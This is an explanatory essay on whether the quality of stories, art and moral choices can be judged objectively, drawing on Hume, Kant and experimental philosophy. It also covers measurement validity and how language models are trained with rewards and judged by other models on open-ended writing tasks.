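# Whether aesthetic quality can be measured objectively, and how open-ended tasks should be rewarded

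## What do "quality", "objective" and "reward" mean here?

People argue about which poems, paintings and moral choices are better as though somebody could be mistaken. Whether anybody can be mistaken is an old question in aesthetics, the philosophy of beauty and taste. Developers of AI systems now face it too, because they improve a system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to raise the scores, and much of what people ask for (a wedding speech, a condolence letter, a short story) has no best answer to look up. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, cite an analysis of ChatGPT use by Chatterji and colleagues in which writing accounts for roughly a quarter of all messages and about 40 per cent of work-related ones.

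A short story about a woman who clears out her dead father's house could end in two ways. The plain ending reads: "She locked the door, pushed the key through the letterbox and walked to the bus." The ornate ending reads: "She turned the key on forty winters of her father's silence, and the dusk, which had waited all day at the gate like an old dog, rose and walked her down the hill."

Three readers compare the two endings. Ruth thinks the plain ending is better, the ornate one is overwritten, and any careful reader would come to agree with her. Dev thinks the ornate ending finishes the story and the plain one merely stops. Ines enjoys the ornate ending more and would rather reread it, but thinks the plain one is the better piece of writing.

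Ines is not confused, because which ending she likes more and which is better written are separate questions. The three readers would choose the ornate ending by two votes to one if asked which they like more, but the plain one by the same margin if asked which is better written.

### Liking, beauty, artistic merit and moral quality

The word "quality" covers several things, and mere liking is the easiest to set apart. Immanuel Kant's example, from 1790, was the taste of Canary wine. If one drinker enjoys it and another does not, neither is wrong, because each has only reported a preference. Beauty also has to do with pleasure, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003), unlike with wine, someone who confidently calls a thing beautiful takes the opposite judgement to be incorrect.

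Artistic merit is how good a work is as a work of art. Critics judge it by craft, originality and insight as well as beauty. Beauty is neither necessary nor sufficient for artistic merit. A sunset can be beautiful but has no artistic merit because nobody made it, and a harrowing story can be a fine one without being beautiful.

Moral quality belongs to actions, characters and choices, and to works insofar as they take a stand on them. Kant distinguished it from beauty by arguing that pleasure in what is morally good involves wanting something, unlike pleasure in the beautiful. If the ornate ending made the father's cruelty look charming, a reader could find the ending beautiful and skilful but still object to it morally.

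### Three senses of "objective"

The philosopher Douglas, in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, distinguishes eight senses of "objective" that people can check in practice, and argues that none reduces to the others. To judge quality, we only need to distinguish three senses, one of which she deliberately leaves off her list.

The strongest sense of "objective" is mind-independence. A claim is mind-independent if it is true or false whatever anyone feels or believes about it. Temperature is the usual example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes a day in Durham that feels very hot to a local and very cold to a visitor from Mexico, though both accept that it is 21°C. If the quality of prose were like that, one of the two endings could be better even if every reader who ever lived preferred the other. Douglas leaves this sense off her list because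 nobody can check whether a piece of knowledge is independent of all human knowers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on aesthetic judgement uses "mind-independence" for the much weaker idea that my thinking something is beautiful does not make it beautiful. Ruth, who now thinks she was wrong about the novels she loved at fifteen, can accept this and still believe that beauty depends on how human beings respond to things.

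A judgement has intersubjective validity if it is right or wrong for everyone, even though it rests on feeling. Kant held that people claim this validity when they call something beautiful. The speaker, he wrote, "judges not merely for himself, but for everyone". Ruth makes such a claim when she calls the ornate ending overwritten. Philosophers dispute whether any judgement of beauty can have this validity. A headcount would not settle the dispute, since on Kant's account the majority can be wrong about beauty. Intersubjective validity is therefore different from actual agreement, which Douglas calls concordant objectivity. She warns that observers who agree may share an illusion or a bias.

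The remaining sense concerns only the procedure. A result is procedurally objective if anyone who follows the procedure would reach it. Douglas's example is a multiple-choice test, where every marker using the same answer key reaches the same total. She adds that such a procedure removes individual judgement but not values, because the people who wrote the rules put their values into them. The consumer-price index is an example. The Nixon administration tied social security payments to it so that increases would no longer depend on party politics. But the index rests on the assumption that if a consumer prefers one bundle of goods to another, that bundle is better for her. The philosopher Julian Reiss calls this assumption ethically charged. Anyone who computes the quality of a story from readers' preferences makes much the same assumption, which Ines would dispute.

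A score can be procedurally objective without being objective in any other sense. Suppose a program awards an ending one point per word, so the plain ending gets 15 and the ornate one 33. Ruth, Dev and Ines will get those numbers every time they run it. But the result gives Ruth no reason to change her mind, and it reveals a fact only about length, not about literary quality. A program that subtracted a point per word would reverse the ranking and be just as repeatable. A far more elaborate program has the same problem until someone shows that its scores are related to quality.

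### What a measurement needs

Showing that is a measurement problem, and social scientists have worked on it for decades. They judge a measurement by its reliability, which is how far repeated measurements or different judges agree, and its validity, which is how far it captures what it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links each to a kind of error. If Ruth gives the same ending a 6 on Monday and a 4 on Friday for no particular reason, the error is random and her ratings are unreliable. If she always gives a higher score to whichever ending she reads first, the error is systematic and her ratings are invalid, even if they are perfectly consistent.

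A language model can judge answers consistently and still be biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges of other models' answers and collected about 541,000 verdicts. They note that a judge which always picked the first answer would get a perfect score for repeatability. Two of the models, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test–retest reliability above 0.95 but were also influenced by the order of the answers. When the researchers showed every pair in both orders, the share of wins for the first-placed answer differed from one half by 0.192 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemini. Repeating the test in the same order would not have exposed this bias, which other judges almost entirely avoided (the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.004). The high repeatability is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers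 ran every judge at temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from a model's output. Earlier studies they cite found that at temperature 1 the rate of identical verdicts fell from above 95 per cent to as low as 70.

Agreement between two judges needs a correction for luck as well. Two readers who choose between the endings by tossing coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, subtracts this chance agreement:

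$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two readers agree on 75 pairs out of 100 and chance would give 50, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. On a set of 2,391 comparisons that human experts had judged, the best judge that Norman and colleagues tested matched 85 per cent of the human verdicts, excluding pairs the humans called ties. Its kappa was 0.51.

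Validity is harder to establish, because someone has to say what is being measured. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a scheme for this from political science. A researcher starts with a broad idea, such as "a good ending", and narrows it to an explicit definition, perhaps "an ending that resolves what the story has opened, in a voice that fits the rest". The researcher then designs an instrument, such as a set of instructions, a scale from 1 to 7 and a rule for averaging, and uses it to produce the numbers. The scheme separates disagreements about the definition from disagreements about the instrument. Dev may reject the definition because it leaves out surprise, while Ruth accepts it but objects that strangers who read in a hurry are a poor instrument.

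Aesthetic quality is too abstract to have undisputed scores to check new ratings against, so the evidence that ratings are valid is always indirect. A researcher can check whether the ratings cover everything in the definition, whether they rise and fall with other measures of quality, and whether they predict which stories people finish. If the ratings mostly followed something irrelevant, such as length, that would suggest they aren't valid.

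Researchers often don't define the terms they measure. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) gives "creativity" as an example of a term with several reasonable definitions, which often leaves it unclear what an evaluator should measure. Even "fluency", which sounds straightforward, has been defined inconsistently. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three papers that used language models to rate the fluency of the same collection of news summaries. Only one used the original human raters' definition, and it mixed it with "disfluency", a term for a disorder of speech. Another used its own definition, and the third gave none. The human raters had used a scale from 1 to 5, whereas the papers used scales that ranged from 1–3 to 1–100.

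The numbers on an ordinal scale show only order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, where a 10 is harder than a 9 and a 9 is harder than an 8, but the two steps need not be equal. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences. There is no obvious reason to think that ratings from 1 to 7 form an interval scale, although they look like one.

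This makes a difference as soon as anybody takes an average. Suppose that the readers rate how well written the endings are:

| Reader | Plain | Ornate |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 6 | 3 |
| Dev | 3 | 7 |
| Ines | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 5.00 | 4.67 |

The plain ending has the higher average. If the top mark on the scale were 9 instead of 7, because readers reserve it for something exceptional, the ornate ending would win with an average of 5.33. Every reader would still rank the endings as before, so nothing would have changed on an ordinal scale.

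### How a model learns from a reward

A language model takes some text and computes a probability for each word or fragment that might come next. It generates text by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities, so each possible output for a given request has some probability. Researchers call the model a policy when they view it this way. Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of outputs using a reward, which is a number assigned to an output.

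One round goes roughly as follows. The model receives a batch of requests and produces several outputs for each. Something scores every output. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters so that outputs with high scores become more probable and outputs with low scores less so, and the next round begins with the altered model. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a round took 512 requests with 16 outputs each and ended in 16 such adjustments. The quantity that training raises is the average reward:

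$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(y \mid x)]$$

Here $x$ is a request, $y$ an output the policy $\pi_\theta$ produces in reply, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $R$ the reward. Suppose a model can write only the two endings and writes each half the time. If the plain ending earns 1 and the ornate one 0, the average reward is 0.5. If training raises the plain ending's probability to 0.9, the average rises to 0.9. If the word-counting program supplied the reward instead, the same algorithm would push the model towards the ornate ending just as efficiently. Because the target is an average, training treats the scores as if they lay on an interval scale, whether or not they do.

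Some requests are easy to reward well. If the request is "What is 17 + 26?", a program can compare the model's final answer with 43 and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the request is for computer code, a program can run the code against a set of tests. A reward computed in this way is called a verifiable reward. The reward for the sum is procedurally objective, and on the ordinary view of arithmetic, the correctness of the answer is also mind-independent. However, the program checks only the final answer, not the reasoning that led to it.

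When the request is "Finish this story", a program can check that an ending has fewer than fifty words or mentions the key, but it has no stored ending to compare it with, and a new ending might be better than both of those that Ruth, Dev and Ines read. An open-ended task is one like this, with many acceptable answers and no procedure that identifies the best one. Developers usually rely on human judgement for such tasks, or on a model that substitutes for it.

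Human preference data are records of people's choices between outputs. A typical record contains a request, the output a person chose and the one they rejected. Ruth's and Dev's verdicts on the two endings would make two records that contradict each other.

Developers train a reward model on such records to predict how highly people will rate an output. The model can then score millions of new outputs without anyone reading them.

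A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model given written instructions to score an output or compare several. It needs no preference data of its own. Developers use such judges to evaluate finished systems and to supply the reward during training.

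## Can a judgement of beauty be correct?

Ruth calls the ornate ending overwritten because reading it displeases her. She cannot prove it, but she thinks Dev is mistaken. David Hume, in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), and later Kant asked how a judgement based on a feeling could be correct.

Hume found two opposite opinions in common sense. One is that beauty is a feeling in the mind of whoever looks at a thing, so people should be content with their own feelings and not dispute anyone else's. The other is that some opinions about art are absurd, such as ranking John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet, equal to John Milton. Hume thought this as extravagant as claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. He observed that people believe all tastes are equal only when the works are close in merit. Hume found it just as absurd to rank John Bunyan equal to the essayist Joseph Addison.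 That example is less convincing now because Bunyan's reputation has risen, as Sverdlik (1986) points out in *Hume's Key and Aesthetic Rationality*.

The philosopher Nick Zangwill defends Kant's contrast between beauty and Canary wine in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on aesthetic judgement. He says that cooks who seem to know what tastes good know only what most palates enjoy. A person with unusual tastes in food makes no mistake, whereas someone who gets nothing from Shakespeare's sonnets seems to be missing something. So when we call something beautiful, we claim to be correct, as we do when we say "the tower is round", but our judgement rests on pleasure, as "I enjoy this wine" does. Zangwill calls the problem of explaining this combination the Big Question in aesthetics.

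### Realism and the argument from practice

Aesthetic realists hold that there are facts about beauty and artistic merit, so judgements about them can be right or wrong. Zangwill defends the strongest version, in which these facts are mind-independent. The plain ending would have its merit whatever anyone thought of it, just as it has fifteen words. A reader would perceive that merit through pleasure, which could be accurate or inaccurate, as sight can. This explains how Ruth can rely on a feeling and still claim to be right.

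Zangwill's main argument starts from what people do. They argue about films, change their minds and dismiss some opinions as silly. This behaviour makes sense if there are facts about beauty, and anyone who denies those facts has to explain it another way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he adds that people who call beauty relative do not live by their theory, since they go on praising and condemning music, landscapes and household objects. He also does not think relativism is the more tolerant view, because if no judgement is better than any other, relativists can never be wrong, while people who believe in right answers can admit they may have missed one.

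The hardest problem for this kind of realism is to explain what a mind-independent fact about beauty would be and how we could detect it through pleasure. A thermometer registers the temperature however people feel about it. But the evidence that an ending is beautiful seems to be that people who read it well take pleasure in it, and it is hard to make sense of a beauty that no creature could ever enjoy. The argument from practice also depends on a testable claim about ordinary people.

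### What do ordinary people believe?

Philosophers since Hume had mostly assumed that people treat judgements of beauty as correct or incorrect. *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum* (Cova, Olivola and colleagues, 2019) describes how Florian Cova and Nicolas Pain tested this assumption in 2012. They gave 60 French undergraduates short descriptions of disagreements about facts, food and beauty. Most students said that in disagreements about beauty, as in those about food, neither side was right or wrong and everyone was entitled to an opinion. Cova and Pain also asked another 20 people to think of something they found very beautiful and imagine someone denying that it was. Only 10 per cent said that one person would be right and the other wrong.

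All 80 participants were students in Paris's Latin Quarter, and critics suspected that their answers reflected a fashionable relativism. Cova and colleagues therefore repeated the last experiment with 2,392 people in 19 countries. Only 7 per cent said that one party was correct and the other was not, while 41 per cent said that both were correct and 52 per cent said that it made no sense to talk about correctness. The view that only one party was correct was the least popular in every region, although its share ranged from 4.8 per cent in Europe to 22 per cent in South and Southeast Asia. The people who held it were also the least confident. By contrast, in a survey of more than 3,000 professional philosophers, 41 per cent called aesthetic value objective and 34.5 per cent called it subjective. Cova and colleagues suggest that specialists in aesthetics may have mistaken their own view for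 common sense.

The wording probably made the 7 per cent too low. The imagined opponent says that he does not *find* the thing beautiful, which is a report about himself and contradicts nobody. In a follow-up with 214 Americans, 13 per cent said that one party was correct when two people differed over whether they found a painting beautiful. When the dispute was about whether a distant tower was round, 70 per cent said so. The method is imperfect, since almost a third of participants did not say that either party was correct even about the tower. In another follow-up, one speaker said that the painting was beautiful and the other said that it was not, and 23 per cent of participants said that one of them was correct, compared with 7 per cent in the original study.

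Zangwill raised a different worry: people might say that neither side is right because neither has good reasons, while still believing that one of them happens to be correct. In *Experimental philosophy of aesthetics*, Cova describes an experiment in which participants could choose this as a separate answer. The table shows the percentage who chose each main answer.

| Disputed claim | One is right | There is an answer, but neither can know it | Both are right, because it depends on the person or situation | No fact of the matter |
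|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars is smaller than Jupiter | 97.2 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Caesar ate soup on his 21st birthday | 15.0 | 45.8 | 2.8 | 30.8 |
| This hamburger is tasty | 1.9 | 0.9 | 61.7 | 26.2 |
| The Mona Lisa is beautiful | 2.8 | 2.8 | 41.1 | 40.2 |

Nearly half of the people asked thought this way about Caesar's soup, so Zangwill was right that some people do. But hardly anyone thought this way about the Mona Lisa, so his worry does not explain the results for beauty.

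Hume would have objected that these questions concern single works, whereas people notice that tastes are unequal when they compare a great work with a poor one. But Cova reports that most people also called it a matter of opinion whether Shakespeare was a better writer than the thriller writer Dan Brown. In three studies, Rabb and colleagues varied how far the works differed in reputation and how much participants liked each one. Neither made any difference, and people treated the comparisons much as they treated preferences between colours.

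Multiple-choice questions may still make people look more extreme than they are. A later study in the journal *Philosophical Psychology* asked 142 people in Britain and the United States about two people from different cultures who disagree over whether an object is beautiful. When they had to choose one of four answers, only one participant answered that one party was right and the other was not. But when the same participants rated the statement that the object really is either beautiful or not beautiful, whatever the two people think, 17 per cent agreed and 69 per cent disagreed. In another of the study's experiments, most people accepted that a painting can seem more beautiful than it really is. Many people apparently accept that a judgement of beauty can be mistaken, but not that one side in a disagreement must be mistaken.

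Defenders of the traditional puzzle reply that people's behaviour matters more than their survey answers. Zangwill compares the respondents to beginners in moral philosophy who insist that no moral view is more correct than another, and then condemn anyone who denies it. *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test*, by Contesi, Terrone and colleagues, argues that the surveys support the puzzle. Everyone already knew that people say there is no disputing about taste. The puzzle is that the same people then dispute about it, defer to experts and dismiss some opinions as absurd. The paper compares them with employers who sincerely reject racism but pass over applicants with black-sounding names. Asking those employers whether they were racist would be a poor test of their prejudice. To get rid of the puzzle, researchers would have to show that people also behave as though beauty were subjective.

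Contesi and his colleagues are right about what the questionnaires can show, but behaviour is ambiguous too. Two people who argue about a film may each be trying to get the other to see it their way, as Cova and colleagues suggest. In an experiment by Murray, most people were willing to say they disagreed with someone's verdict on what was beautiful or delicious without calling it incorrect. People do distinguish good taste from bad, but Cova notes that they also do so for food and wine, where few philosophers think there are facts to get right. People's habits therefore give realists some evidence, though less than they used to claim. Those habits could also rest on a mistake. Zangwill concedes that even if our practice presupposes facts about beauty, that would not show the presupposition is justified.

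### Hume's true judges

Hume thought that beauty depends on feeling and that feelings cannot be true or false. But he also thought that people's feelings are not equally good guides to beauty, and that some verdicts of taste are better than others. *Hume's Aesthetics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes him as neither a realist nor a relativist.

Hume observed that some works, such as Homer's, have pleased readers for many centuries and in many countries. He inferred that human nature makes certain qualities pleasing, and that opinions differ because many people fail to notice those qualities or are distracted. In his account, a true judge has delicacy of taste, which means noticing small merits and faults that others miss. The judge has also had practice with works of the kind in question, has compared many of them, is free from prejudice, and has the good sense to see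 how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose. Hume took the joint verdict of such judges to be the standard of taste.

Hume illustrated delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two kinsmen of Sancho Panza taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Others laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds an iron key on a leather thong.

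Sverdlik argues that Hume cannot have meant the story to show that physical evidence can settle a dispute about taste, though it seems to show this. The company could admit that the wine tastes of iron and still insist that iron improves it. And if two listeners disagree about whether a Scarlatti sonata sounds bittersweet, there is no similar physical evidence to find. Hume compared the key to a general principle that both sides accept. Suppose a man calls a wine good and a woman calls it faulty. She gets him to agree, from other wines they have both tried, that a metallic taste is a fault. She then gets him to notice the metallic taste in this wine, and he has to admit that his palate missed it.

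Ruth could try the same argument on Dev. She might remind him of other stories in which an elaborate simile distracted him from what was happening, and then point to the dusk that waits "like an old dog". Dev could reply that this simile does not distract him. He could also give up the principle, because he enjoys this simile even though it is elaborate. Hume would have trouble answering, because he held that whatever pleases people in a work cannot be a fault.

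Ruth could instead point out that she has read far more fiction than Dev. On Sverdlik's account, this would not settle the matter either, because no real critic is ideal and this ending may be one of her blind spots. A little more experience also does not reliably bring people closer to the right answer. For example, a listener who becomes slightly more familiar with classical music can go from admiring Tchaikovsky to despising him.

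The best-known objection to Hume is that he argues in a circle. Good art is whatever the true judges approve of, but we seem to need to know which art is good before we can tell who the true judges are. We can check somebody's good sense and freedom from prejudice in other areas of life, but delicacy of taste is harder to check this way, because it means being sensitive to the features that make art better or worse.

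Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, replies that Hume has an independent starting point in the test of time. We can find out which works have pleased people for centuries without knowing who the good judges are. Critics can then extract rough rules from those works and use them to find people with delicacy, who notice small faults and merits that others miss. Windsor's example is Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*. Admiring the painting is no evidence of delicacy, since everyone agrees it is great, but noticing that one disciple's receding hand is too large for the perspective is some evidence. People who repeatedly pass such tests are qualified to judge new works as a whole. The rules can't replace these judges because they deal only with particular features.

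This reply avoids the circularity, but it relies entirely on the test of time. Caravaggio was out of favour from the middle of the seventeenth century until the twentieth, when, on the usual account, the critic Roberto Longhi rediscovered him. So good critics seem to help decide which works pass the test. Windsor answers that it doesn't matter who starts the acclaim, so long as it becomes general and lasts. But Hume never said how many centuries or countries were enough, and his own examples came from the Western classical tradition.

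Windsor concludes that Hume was too quick to call his standard universal, though his argument was not circular. Even Hume's list of the qualities of a true judge may not suit every art, since people may best appreciate some dance music while intoxicated, with their good sense impaired. Windsor proposes several "worlds" of shared taste, each with its own principles and good critics. This revised view is more plausible than Hume's but can settle fewer disputes. If Ruth belongs to a world of spare prose and Dev to a world of lyrical prose, neither world's principles can determine which of them is right.

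### Why care what ideal critics enjoy?

Later philosophers turned Hume's standard into an account of what beauty is. On a response-dependent view, a thing is beautiful if and only if suitable judges would take pleasure in it under suitable conditions. The usual comparison is with colour, since on one account grass is green if it looks green to normal observers in daylight. In 1995, Alan Goldman argued that whether an aesthetic judgement is correct depends on how ideal critics would react. Cova and colleagues call him an anti-realist because he thinks aesthetic properties depend on minds. But he also thinks ordinary people can be wrong about these properties, so he is a realist on a broader definition of realism.

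Views like Goldman's keep the connection between beauty and pleasure without implying that the majority is always right. They also explain how Ruth could have been wrong about the novels she loved at fifteen. The problem is that ideal critics may disagree. Hume admitted that his true judges would still disagree because of differences in temperament and in the manners and morals of their countries. One might prefer love poetry and another sober reflection, and he thought neither was to blame.

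Jerrold Levinson asked in 2002 why an ordinary person should care what ideal critics enjoy. Suppose the critics would all prefer the plain ending. Ines already thinks that ending is better written, but she would still rather reread the ornate one, and it is not obvious why the critics' pleasure should give her a reason to change. Comparing beauty to colour doesn't answer the question, because when we call something beautiful we also recommend it to other people, which we don't do when we call grass green.

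According to Windsor, Levinson answers that true judges can fully appreciate masterpieces and guide the rest of us to more rewarding experiences of art. Their preferences are a clue to what we would enjoy if we learned to read, look or listen as they do. Hume had noticed that many people with a faint sense of beauty can relish a fine stroke once somebody points it out.

This gives Ines a reason to reread the plain ending alongside a good critic's comments. The reason is weaker if she could never share the critic's pleasure, or if years of training would take away more enjoyment than they brought. She would also do better to consult critics whose sensibility resembles her own, which again means several standards instead of one. People already seem to treat critics more as guides than as authorities. In an experiment by Andow that Cova describes, most participants thought it wrong to believe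 that a painting was beautiful just because an expert had said so.

### Kant's universal claim without a concept

Hume relied on what has pleased people, but Kant thought that no amount of agreement could justify the claim that everyone *ought* to find a thing beautiful. Kant also rejected Hume's principles of taste. He held that we don't apply a concept to something when we call it beautiful, so no list of features can prove that a story is beautiful. On this view, Ruth cannot prove her opinion to Dev and can only ask him to read the ending again.

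Ruth may still demand his agreement, Kant argued, because of where her pleasure comes from. When we find something beautiful, imagination and understanding work together freely and harmoniously, without settling on a concept of the thing. Everybody uses these two faculties to make sense of the world, and Ruth's pleasure does not depend on her own desires, so she may expect it of anyone else who sets their desires aside when reading the ending.

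Kant's theory explains why people who disagree about art point to features of the work, and why counting how many people agree doesn't settle the argument. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls his account of the pleasure highly controversial and not particularly plausible. If ordinary perception also requires the two faculties to work together, Kant needs to explain why not everything we perceive is beautiful. And even if Ruth and Dev have the same faculties, the same sentence might not bring those faculties into harmony in both of them, because they have read different books and lost different people.

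Zangwill thinks Kant described the problem correctly even if he failed to solve it. Zangwill prefers a plainer account of the demand for agreement, in which saying that others ought to agree with Ruth means only that, if she is right, their disagreement is incorrect. A person too grief-stricken to enjoy a great novel does nothing blameworthy. This account clarifies the demand but does not show that Ruth or anyone else is ever right.

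### Relativism, quasi-realism and error theory

Relativists hold that a judgement of beauty is correct or incorrect only relative to a standard of taste, which may belong to a culture or to a single person. Their best argument is that some disagreements seem faultless. Dev and Ruth have both read carefully and neither has misunderstood anything, yet they still disagree. A realist has to say that one of them is mistaken.

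A faultless disagreement is surprisingly hard to describe without contradiction. If "the ornate ending is better" just means "it is better by my standards", Dev and Ruth don't disagree, just as two people don't disagree when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not". Some relativists therefore say that Dev asserts and Ruth denies the same claim, which is true by Dev's standards and false by Ruth's. That preserves the disagreement, but relativists still have to explain why the two should go on arguing once they understand that the claim is true by one's standards and false by the other's. Perhaps they want to share a taste, as friends often do.

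Relativists also have to accept that a reader whose standards put Ogilby above Milton is as correct as everyone else. They would have to say that Ruth's taste has changed since she was fifteen, but has improved only by the standards she has now. A relativist could reply that some standards are better because they come from wider reading or closer attention, but that reply restores most of Hume's account of true judges.

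Quasi-realists hold that calling something beautiful expresses approval of it rather than describing it, and they try to explain why we can still talk about truth and error. When Ruth says "It's true that the ending is overwritten", she repeats her disapproval. When she says "I might be wrong", she admits that a more careful reading could change her attitude and that she would consider the change an improvement. Cain Todd defended a view of this kind in 2004. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also allows for a modest notion of truth in aesthetics, on which a true judgement is simply one that is better than its opposite and need not correspond to any aesthetic reality.

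Quasi-realism has the advantage of preserving ordinary talk about beauty without any mysterious facts, but it has trouble explaining what makes a changed attitude an improvement. If what makes it an improvement is only another of Ruth's attitudes, Dev can hold the opposite attitude just as sincerely. If it is something more, quasi-realists need to explain what it is, and they may end up with the kind of fact they set out to avoid.

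Error theorists agree with realists that people claim to state facts about beauty, but think there are no such facts. J. L. Mackie, who is better known for saying this about morality, held that people project values onto the world and then believe they found them there. The literary theorist Gérard Genette gave a similar account of art. As Cova and colleagues summarise him, we enjoy a thing and mistake our enjoyment for one of its qualities. The theory explains why beauty seems to belong to things and why nobody can say what kind of property it is.

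But error theory also implies that "Milton was a better poet than Ogilby" is false, along with every other claim that one work is better than another. Most error theorists would want to replace such claims with others, such as that Milton is better by standards worth having, and they would then face the same questions as relativists. The surveys are also a problem for the theory, because if most people do not think that one side of a dispute about beauty must be wrong, there may be no widespread error to explain.

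### Does disagreement show that there is no fact?

Disagreement among readers doesn't by itself show that there is no fact about beauty, though people often infer this. Two walkers can disagree about a distant tower that has a definite shape. There can also be a fact that nobody can discover, such as whether Caesar ate soup on his 21st birthday. And people may disagree about a story because one of them was tired, skipped a page or dislikes the author.

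A better argument starts from disagreement that remains after everyone has read carefully, learned the relevant facts and put prejudice aside. Mackie's explanation is more attractive in such cases. If two careful readers still differ because they grew up with different books, we can explain both responses without supposing that either has perceived a fact about beauty.

How serious a problem this disagreement is depends on the theory of beauty. If beauty is mind-independent, even the best judges could be wrong about it, so their disagreement does not prove that there is no fact, though it gives Ruth less reason to think she knows it. On a response-dependent view, beauty consists only in the responses of suitable judges, so if they remain permanently divided on a question, there is no fact about it.

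They need not be divided about everything. Zangwill allows that there may be no right answer when we compare two very different things, although there is one in many other cases. A response-dependent view can say when. On a strict version, one work $A$ is better than another work $B$ only if the qualified judges are unanimous:

$$A \succ B \iff \text{every qualified judge prefers } A \text{ to } B$$

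This produces a ranking with gaps. Suppose Ruth and Dev are both qualified judges, and a third writer submits the ending "And then she went home, and that was that." If every qualified judge likes this ending less than both the plain one and the ornate one, it is worse than both, and anyone who prefers it is mistaken. But Ruth and Dev still disagree about the plain and ornate endings, so neither of those is better than the other. Ruth would be right to rank the new ending last but wrong to think that Dev must have misjudged the ornate one. How large the gaps are depends on how much people agree, which has to be measured.

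## Is moral quality easier to score than beauty?

Ruth and Dev may have to leave the two endings unranked, but a moral disagreement is harder to leave unresolved. Suppose the woman in the story is clearing her father's house and finds a note in which he promised to repay a neighbour £2,000. The neighbour is old and has forgotten the loan. The woman burns the note. Ruth thinks this was wrong, but Dev thinks the debt was her father's and ended when he died.

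Ruth and Dev have more to say to each other about the note than about the simile, because each keeps giving reasons that the other accepts as relevant. Ruth can ask whether Dev would feel the same if the neighbour still remembered the debt. Dev may admit that forgetting a debt doesn't cancel it, but insist that the daughter promised nothing. Ruth may ask who inherited the house, since a person who takes the house can hardly refuse the debts.

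### Reasons, principles and descriptions

People give reasons for aesthetic judgements too. How this fits with the idea that we perceive beauty is a standing problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009). But morality seems to have principles as well as reasons. Hanson (2018), in *Moral Realism, Aesthetic Realism, and the Asymmetry Claim*, distinguishes decisive principles, which name features that guarantee a verdict, from contributory principles, which name features that merely count for or against. Most people accept some contributory principles in morality, such as that keeping a promise counts in favour of an action and that lying or stealing counts against it. Philosophers have found hardly any principles of beauty that are as widely accepted.

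It is therefore easier to list what a moral answer should consider than what a good ending should contain. But the list alone does not determine a score. Ruth and Dev both accept that debts matter and that people aren't bound by promises they never made, yet they weigh the two differently. Some philosophers, known as particularists, deny that moral judgement depends on principles at all. Jonathan Dancy, the best known of them, supports his view by comparing morality with aesthetics, where he thinks it is uncontroversial that there are no principles.

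Moral quality is also easier to judge from a description than beauty is. Anyone who hears an accurate and detailed account of what the woman did can judge it, but someone who hears a painting described ("impressionist, a lot of blue, three figures outdoors") cannot tell whether it is beautiful. Hanson points out that the reverse is true of photographs, which can show that a building is beautiful but not whether someone who tripped a stranger meant to.

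This makes moral choices easier to score, because a paragraph can hold most of what matters. But it also lets whoever writes the paragraph influence the verdict, which may change if they leave out that the neighbour can no longer afford to heat his house. The endings don't have this problem, because a judge reads the whole work rather than a description of it.

### Does realism about one commit you to the other?

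Many philosophers believe in mind-independent moral facts. They hold that slavery would be wrong even if everybody, including ideally informed observers, approved of it. Very few would say that Venice would be beautiful even if no ideal observer could enjoy it. Hanson asks what justifies treating morality and beauty differently, and rejects five answers.

The beauty of a painting or a song depends on colours or sounds, which arguably depend on minds, but this does not seem to make beauty less objective than morality. The wrongness of a cruel remark also depends on things that exist only in minds, such as intentions and hurt feelings. Moral realists accept this and deny only that the remark is wrong *because* people disapprove of it.

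Another answer is that beauty consists in the pleasure of suitable judges. Hanson replies that this assumes what it is supposed to prove, because a realist can agree that beauty usually gives pleasure without accepting that it consists in pleasure. She also doubts that we have to feel pleasure to judge something beautiful. "It's beautiful but I don't like it" doesn't sound absurd the way "It's true but I don't believe it" does, and Ines holds a similar pair of opinions about the plain ending. If anything, "It's morally good but I don't approve of it" sounds worse than the sentence about beauty.

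The other three arguments are based on limits on aesthetic judgement: we can't judge beauty from a description, we have to see the thing for ourselves, and we don't apply principles. Each is meant to show that judgements of beauty must essentially involve feelings. Hanson explains the first two limits in a more mundane way. A judge has to be aware of the features that matter, and a description of a painting does not convey how it looks. For the lack of principles, she uses the philosopher Robert Audi's comparison with recognising faces. We recognise Karl from his features without being able to state a rule that connects them to him, and nobody infers that recognising him is a matter of feeling.

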